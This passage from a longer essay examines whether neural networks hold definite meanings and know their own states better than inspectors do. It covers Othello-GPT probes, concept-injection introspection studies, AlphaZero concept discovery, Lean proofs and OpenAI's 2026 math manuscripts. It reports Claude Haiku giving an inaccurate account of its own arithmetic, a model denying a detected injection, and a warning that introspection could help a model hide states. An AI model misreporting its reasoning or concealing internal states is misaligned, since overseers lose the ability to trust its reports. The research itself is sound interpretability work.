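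Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 percent of positions. A version trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, at 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games. The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use weighted sums, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, while probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. On a network with random weights, these more complex probes were wrong about 25 percent of the time, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

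The linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, looked at the same network and asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

| What the probe looks for | Type of probe | Accuracy |
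|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | With an extra layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. This has the same form as "exclusive or", which no single weighted sum can compute, so a linear probe for "black" was bound to perform poorly.

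Intervention experiments show that the network uses a representation of the board, but they hardly favour describing the discs as "mine" and "yours" over "black" and "white". Both teams changed the activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. With no intervention, there were 2.72 errors per position on average, counting illegal moves the network predicted and legal ones it missed. Pushing the activations along the linear "mine" or "yours" direction reduced this to 0.10, and the older method, based on the complex probe for black and white, reduced it to 0.12.

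The simplicity of the linear probe is better evidence because it reflects how the network computes, not human taste. Each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can detect "mine" directly but would need further steps to recover "black". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's, switching at every turn. Such heads would have no obvious use in a network organised around black and white.

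### Later tests of the board

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) studied smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest had one layer and made legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes could read the board state from the activations of both this network and a four-layer version, but only the four-layer version used that information to choose moves. Probes alone would have suggested that the activations had the same meaning in both networks.

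The training games also matter. When Li and colleagues trained a network on about 100,000 games by human players instead of random ones, their complex probes read the board with less than 10 percent error. But in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), a network trained on human games failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make legal moves it had not chosen, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

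Even in the original Othello-GPT, the network's internal board does not fully explain its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Yet changing the internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both methods. Both readings are then partly true, and researchers can measure when each applies.

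Experiments like these exclude many readings, but preferring linear ones still relies on an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly non-linear form. It also reports that nobody had found a non-linear representation with a demonstrated causal role in a large pretrained language model. The assumption looks reasonable for such models, although researchers mostly use linear methods, which would tend to miss an exception.

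### Agreement between models

If separately trained networks arrive at the same representation, an inspector is less likely to have read it into them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and compared the activations of several pairs. For each pair, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then measured the similarity. The scores ranged from 69 to 97 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect match. They fitted some of the maps without specifying which positions corresponded, which makes the agreement more impressive.

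This is weaker evidence for a shared board than it first appears. The models in the comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time. The models may have agreed about something simpler, such as which squares players had already used. The fitting also produces some similarity by itself. In *MetaOthello* (2026), a different Othello experiment, Chawla, Hall and Lovato rotated one set of random directions to fit another as closely as possible and got an average similarity of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Their set-up is too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a score near 70 percent means little without a baseline.

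Chawla and colleagues have stronger evidence about agreement within a single network. They trained it on ordinary Othello and on a version in which every square had a new, arbitrary name. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98. The researchers then gave the network an ordinary game and applied the same rotation to the network's activations at one layer. At any layer except the last, this made the network predict the right moves for the renamed game almost perfectly. So the network had learned one structure and used it under both sets of names.

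But agreement of this kind concerns structure, and Putnam's reassignments leave structure intact. In Othello, for example, the starting board looks the same when turned through 180 degrees, so swapping the name of every square with that of the square opposite turns any legal game into another legal game. The opening moves C5 and F4 would change places. If a network is trained on random legal games, nothing in those games determines which of the two squares its state for "C5" stands for. People settle this when they decide which symbol to print on which square. Researchers can discover that the network tracks a board, and which squares are neighbours, but which corner a state refers to depends on how people use the symbols.

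### The same problem in human minds

Quine and Kripke developed their arguments about people. Quine thought that translation was indeterminate even between neighbours who speak the same language, because one could reinterpret the other's "rabbit" and then reinterpret her other words to fit. Kripke's puzzle applies to anyone who asks what they themselves meant by "plus" last year. If these arguments show that a network has no definite meanings, they show the same about its designers. The designers' intentions then couldn't settle what the network computes either, because those intentions would be just as indefinite.

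Most philosophers think that something gives human thoughts a reasonably definite meaning. It might be causal contact with things, the naturalness of some properties, or the history that gave our mental states their functions. Whether each of these also gives a network's states a reasonably definite meaning may depend on the network. For example, a robot that plays Othello on a wooden board has contact with the board, but Othello-GPT never did.

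If no fact decides between two readings, as may be true of the adding networks' state for undecided columns, neither reading is correct, so the network can't have access to a correct reading that its designers miss. Axioms don't give a machine access to a meaning its designers lack either. A program that checks proofs in Peano arithmetic uses the same sentences as the mathematician who wrote it, and those sentences are also true of structures other than the ordinary numbers. If the mathematician means the ordinary numbers because she can count and calculate, a machine that counts and calculates might mean them in the same way.

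## Whether a system knows its own states better than its inspectors do

Even where a network's state has a definite meaning, the network can misreport it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total in the nineties, only 95 fits. But when asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

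The likely reason is that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many explanations of carrying but no description of the two paths. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the computation.

In this case the inspectors knew more about the system than it could report. To understand its own meanings in a way its designers cannot inspect, a system would need some access to those meanings that inspectors lack.

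### What counts as privileged access

A system has privileged access to its states if it can report them more reliably than an outsider with comparable resources could. A true statement about itself does not establish this. A language model may correctly say that it is a transformer, but it learned this from text rather than by checking its own construction. A model that trainers have corrected thousands of times for multiplication errors may say that it is bad at multiplication, but any other model that had seen the corrections could say the same about it.

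The choice of outsider also matters. Some experiments compare a model with another model that has seen only its behaviour, while others let the outsider read its activations. Designers are in the second position. (Privileged access would not make a system certain of its own soundness either, for the reasons Chalmers gave against Penrose.)

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In a typical question, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were given the text "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then checked its prediction by having it complete the text.

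Without training on the task, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 questions about itself, and trained a second model to answer the same questions about the first. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Training on more examples did not close the gap.

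The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so it was not simply repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model begins to compute its answer internally and then reads the second character off the result. This would explain why the models failed on longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't compose a story in one step. The advantage also disappeared when Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

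If the models do work this way, they have an advantage over other models but not over their designers, who can run them on the same sentence and read the whole answer.

Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data. GPT-4o may predict Llama's answers less well than Llama does just because the two models differ, even if Llama has no special access to its own states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

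The researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it about the grammar. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. On the pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words, where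 there was no correct answer that could have made all the models agree.

Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not train the models for the task, and they accept that larger commercial models might do better. But training does not always produce an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to judge claims about how they would behave. Each model improved substantially, but the other model predicted its behaviour just as well after being trained on it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports a similar result for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models' temperatures.

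### Planting a concept

A more direct test is to change one of a model's internal states and ask whether it notices. Lindsey did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), whose results Anthropic had presented in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. To find a model's pattern for a concept such as dust, one of 50 he used, he recorded its activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations at one layer.

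Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether the patterns simply made "yes" more likely, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and it did not say "yes" more often.

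But most trials failed. In one, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Some successful answers described the injected thought as a whisper or a gentle intrusion, though Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal states, and not only on descriptions of language models in its training text. But the experiment also made the model claim an intention it had never had, and Lindsey knew the claim was false because he had planted the pattern.

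### Detecting a thought or a disturbance

Only Anthropic can change Claude's activations, so later researchers have mostly had to use open models. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model in *Detecting the Disturbance*.

After an injection, the model became more likely to say "yes" to any question, and this bias explained all of its apparent success at detection. Lindsey's check makes that explanation unlikely for Opus 4.1. The Llama model was also tested on a task where saying "yes" could not help, which was to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. It was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but it did well only when the injection was in an early layer.

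A model might also detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In Lindsey's experiment, "apple" was also among the most frequent false alarms from a Claude variant trained to avoid refusals.

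In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's version of the test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models' reports may therefore show only that something was unusual.

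Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report may come from a very simple mechanism, though they do not conclude that models cannot introspect. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without representing its own states as states. Lindsey also requires a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about dust", and says that his experiments give only indirect evidence of one.

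Some evidence suggests that models can detect more than the presence of a disturbance. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry about 3.17 bits, so the model could partly identify the concept, but far from reliably. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected some injections without any false alarms across a range of prompts. The models did best in the role of a trained assistant, which suggests that the later stages of training bring out most of this ability.

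### Comparing the model with an inspector

None of this yet shows that a model knows its own states better than someone who can read its activations. In the Qwen experiment, the inspectors did better. By default the model denied that anyone had injected a concept, while the researchers could see clear signs of detection in its inner layers that faded in the last few layers. The document about introspection raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent with almost no increase in false alarms, so the information had been present even when the model denied the injection.

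Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports about its own activations with a probe's readings of them. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a strong pattern to the activations for one of them, and asked which one they had altered. The finished base model was right 89.6 percent of the time, and a simple probe that read its activations was right 99.1 percent of the time. Early in training, the probe scored 98.3 percent while the model was still guessing. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 percent, far above the 11 percent expected from guessing.

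The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none, but the researchers also chose the setting in which the model did best. When the injection was at a later layer, the model's score fell to 37.7 percent. Still, an outsider could easily read the location of the injection long before the model could report it.

Some earlier evidence for introspection came from experiments in which researchers sorted a model's activations into groups and asked the model to predict the group for new inputs. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well when given only the input words, with no access to the model's internals. In one case, the groups reflected how strongly a model favored a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a claim in the text that the capital was Rome. A classifier could match the model's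 predictions from the words "France" and "Rome" alone.

### Training models to explain themselves

The best case for privileged access comes from models that researchers have trained to report on their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe them. They fed each feature's pattern straight into the explaining model, in place of a word, and trained it to write what kind of text activates that feature. They then tested the explainers on new features and on complete activations:

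| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features: match with existing label | Complete activations: accuracy of description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

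The first column gives another AI's rating of how closely the description matched the label. The second shows how well the description predicted which words would activate the pattern. Both scales run up to 100.

On complete activations, the model did much better than both Qwen and its own larger relative, so general ability was not the main factor. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when Qwen3-8B learned to predict how a hint would affect its own answers to multiple-choice questions. Its predictions were exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9 percent for Qwen3-8B without that training.

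Li and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model explains itself better than other models explain it. But the previous version of Llama did equally well, and the chat version did nearly as well. Having activations in a similar format is what helps, and designers can easily arrange this because they have the model's earlier versions and can copy the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by training copies of Claude to turn its activations into English. So if a model is good at reading its own activations, its inspectors can use it to read them too.

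The labels in the first test also came from an outside method, so the models were mostly learning to reproduce what inspectors had already worked out. They may have learned slightly more than that, since the self-trained model's descriptions predicted the features' activity a little better than the labels did.

### How people compare

People also misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain such choices using shared ideas about why anyone would make them, since observers who only hear about the situation often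 give the same explanation. Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 is similar, because anyone who had been to school could have given it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know some things about themselves better than observers do, such as what they are paying attention to or what they feel, but were sceptical of people's reports about causes. The models in the injection experiments have trouble reporting even the content of their states, because they often detect a change without being able to say what it is about.

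People and models also differ in how closely others can inspect them. Nobody could trace the shoppers' choices inside their brains, so a person's account of her own mind can be poor and still be the best evidence available. Inspectors can read a network's activations, so its self-reports are the best evidence only if they are more accurate than what the inspectors find.

### What would show knowledge that outsiders cannot match

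A convincing test would need a state that one group of researchers had planted and a second group did not know about. Singh and colleagues describe a starting point, a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen amounts of importance to different features when making a decision. The models then reported those amounts accurately. The reports may have come from stored facts about the models and not from monitoring the decision as it happened, but the models could not have learned the amounts from any text.

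To make this a test of privileged access, the second group would receive the trained model, all its activations and as much computing power as the model uses to produce its reports. The group could train probes and near-identical copies of the model, but could not ask the model or its copies about the planted state. The model's reports would have to be more accurate than the group's best reading across many kinds of state. The reports would also have to change when the state changed, and stay the same when researchers changed the prompt but not the state.

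If a model won, the test could show that it reads its own states more reliably or easily than inspectors can, which would be privileged access by the definition above. The test could not prove that no inspector could ever read those states, because the first group can score the reports only if it already knows the right answers.

Outside the test, designers could also learn what the model knew by asking it, though they might have to take its word for it. That works only if the model answers honestly. Lindsey warns that better introspection might also help a model deceive people, and a state that a model can read but will not report would stay hidden from anyone who relied on asking.

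## Concepts and proofs that designers check without understanding

Researchers already had the concepts they planted in models, such as dust and bread. Inspectors face a harder task if a system has learned a concept that people lack. The most careful study of this case comes from chess.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

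### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program, which uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. In each position, the search arrives at a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept is more strongly present in it, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfies this condition:

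v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose the network had only two activations. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along the rejected line they are (1, 1) and then (2, 5). The list v = (1, 0) qualifies because it gives scores of 3 and 4 against 1 and 2. The list (0, 1) does not, because it gives 1 and 2 against 1 and 5. The researchers could search for such a list without ever having to say what the concept was. Many lists would qualify in the real network, so they added more rejected lines, branching off at later moves, and favoured lists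 with few non-zero entries. They also used only positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve something it had learned late.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected more positions that fitted each candidate. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a candidate only if the student learned more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For some of the remaining candidates, the student learned as much from 50 passes through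 a small set of examples as AlphaZero had learned from at least 10,000 rounds of training by self-play.

To filter for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The positions were about equally varied (728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the difference arose inside the network. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would survive both filters.

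This measure of novelty compares what happens in games, which is not quite the same as what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but never get to use it because good opponents avoid the positions where it works.

### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers then asked four grandmasters to learn the concepts. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

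| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The seemingly wasted move matters because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, and White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, that sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king, an idea the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

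Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrain the opponent's plans. They say this description may be incomplete, and that it is not obvious what the examples have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody involved could define. On an ability-based account, this is some understanding of the concept, but on a model-based account, understanding requires more than two correct moves.

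The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, gains and losses distributed this way imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be well above zero, but no comparison group studied other difficult puzzles. The players may have only learned to look for stranger moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier. On the other hand, Schut and colleagues noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure.

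The study can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people could never learn, because the first filter removed any concept that a closely related network could not learn from examples. The 97.6 percent of candidates that were rejected also included noise and ideas the student already knew, so that figure is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people cannot learn. The method would also miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction. The researchers showed that strengthening a concept's direction could improve AlphaZero's play on matching puzzles. They did this for strategic themes that people had already labelled, so we have less evidence that AlphaZero uses the new directions as concepts.

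### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because the concepts had no names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing names for such concepts. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so our existing words often won't describe what a model represents. They want new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

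They tried this on a language model by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. This is good evidence that people can attach a word to something a model does. But people already had the ideas of length and variety, so these results do not show that a new word can teach a concept people lack. A better test would start with a concept like AlphaZero's and check whether people who learned a word for it could recognise it in new positions. Otherwise the word might only give the impression of understanding, as McDermott feared programmers' labels would.

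### Axioms that anyone can list

In mathematics, people can check a machine's results without learning its concepts. Like the short program that checks proofs in Peano arithmetic, the programming language and proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved.

Lean's reference manual lists seven standard axioms, three of which are important in ordinary mathematics:

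- **Propositional extensionality** (`propext`): if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other.
- **Quotient soundness** (`Quot.sound`): when we build a new collection by grouping related things together, related things become equal in it. In arithmetic modulo 113, for example, 150 and 37 become the same number.
- **Choice** (`Classical.choice`): if a collection is not empty, we can take an element from it, even if we have no method for finding one.

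According to Lean's textbook, these axioms are added to a framework of rules for functions and data types. Lean therefore relies on more than its axioms, but people wrote the framework too. Another of the seven axioms, `sorryAx`, lets a user leave a gap by writing "sorry" and fill it in later.

According to Lean's manual, the command `#print axioms` shows every axiom that a proof relies on, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. Examples in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) show that the list depends on the proof as well as the theorem. One proof that 1 + 1 = 2 calculates the answer and uses no axioms. Another calls an automatic routine and relies on propositional extensionality, one of Lean's three standard axioms. The standard proof that every statement is either true or false uses all three.

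A model that proves theorems in Lean therefore has fully visible formal axioms, however opaque its weights are. If it added an axiom of its own, the axiom would appear on the list of axioms. AlphaZero's concepts came without definitions, but a model working in Lean has to define any new mathematical concept it introduces in terms of earlier ones, so a patient reader can unpack it.

How the model chooses its steps may still be hidden. At a given step in a proof, it might be able to apply any of thousands of known theorems. The Lean file shows which one it applied, but not why it chose that one. The model might rely on an assumption that a certain technique usually works on a certain kind of problem. The proof would still be valid even if this assumption were false in general.

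Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Someone who forgets this can state a slightly different problem from the one they intended and get a valid proof of it. So a person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

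In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs did not use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI's model generated the arguments, while its staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. This time only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only an ordinary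 mathematical paper to check, and OpenAI warned that some of these results might contain errors.

The warning was justified within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also corrected proofs, claims and assumptions in 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relayed OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit, but the other Infobae article credits outside experts with finding the error. A finished manuscript from this model is therefore not equivalent to the assured statements that Penrose imagined his robots making.

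Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae reported that he found seven relevant, and that only one had been formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

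### Checking, following and knowing how

Following an argument is different from checking it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was similarly harsh about some of the writing, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work.

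A Lean proof would not have solved this colleague's problem. It could have shown that the result was correct, but a formal proof may have thousands of small steps, with nothing to mark which ones contain the main idea. Conversely, mathematicians can follow a proof that is wrong, as they did with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem.

Checking is also easier to hand over to a machine. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that, by the company's figures, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. People cannot follow hundreds of new arguments nearly that fast. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed even by the list of summaries for the October release,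 which ran to about 40 pages.

People may still come to understand a proof that is hard to follow. Anyone can inspect every step of a Lean proof, and a person or another model could reorganise it, name its main ideas and explain why they work. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases. Its own mathematicians need them too, because training the model did not teach them its proofs.

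Someone who fully understands a proof may still not know how the system found it. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it did not release the prompts, although an independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to release them. Some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, Infobae reported.

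Full prompts and summaries would still leave part of the process unexplained. A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its computation, as it did when Haiku described carrying the 1. Human mathematicians also publish proofs without saying how they thought of them, and often could not say. OpenAI's researchers can record the model's activations while it works and look for what leads it to choose one technique over another. Mathematicians outside the company can check the finished proofs, but they cannot study the activations without the weights.
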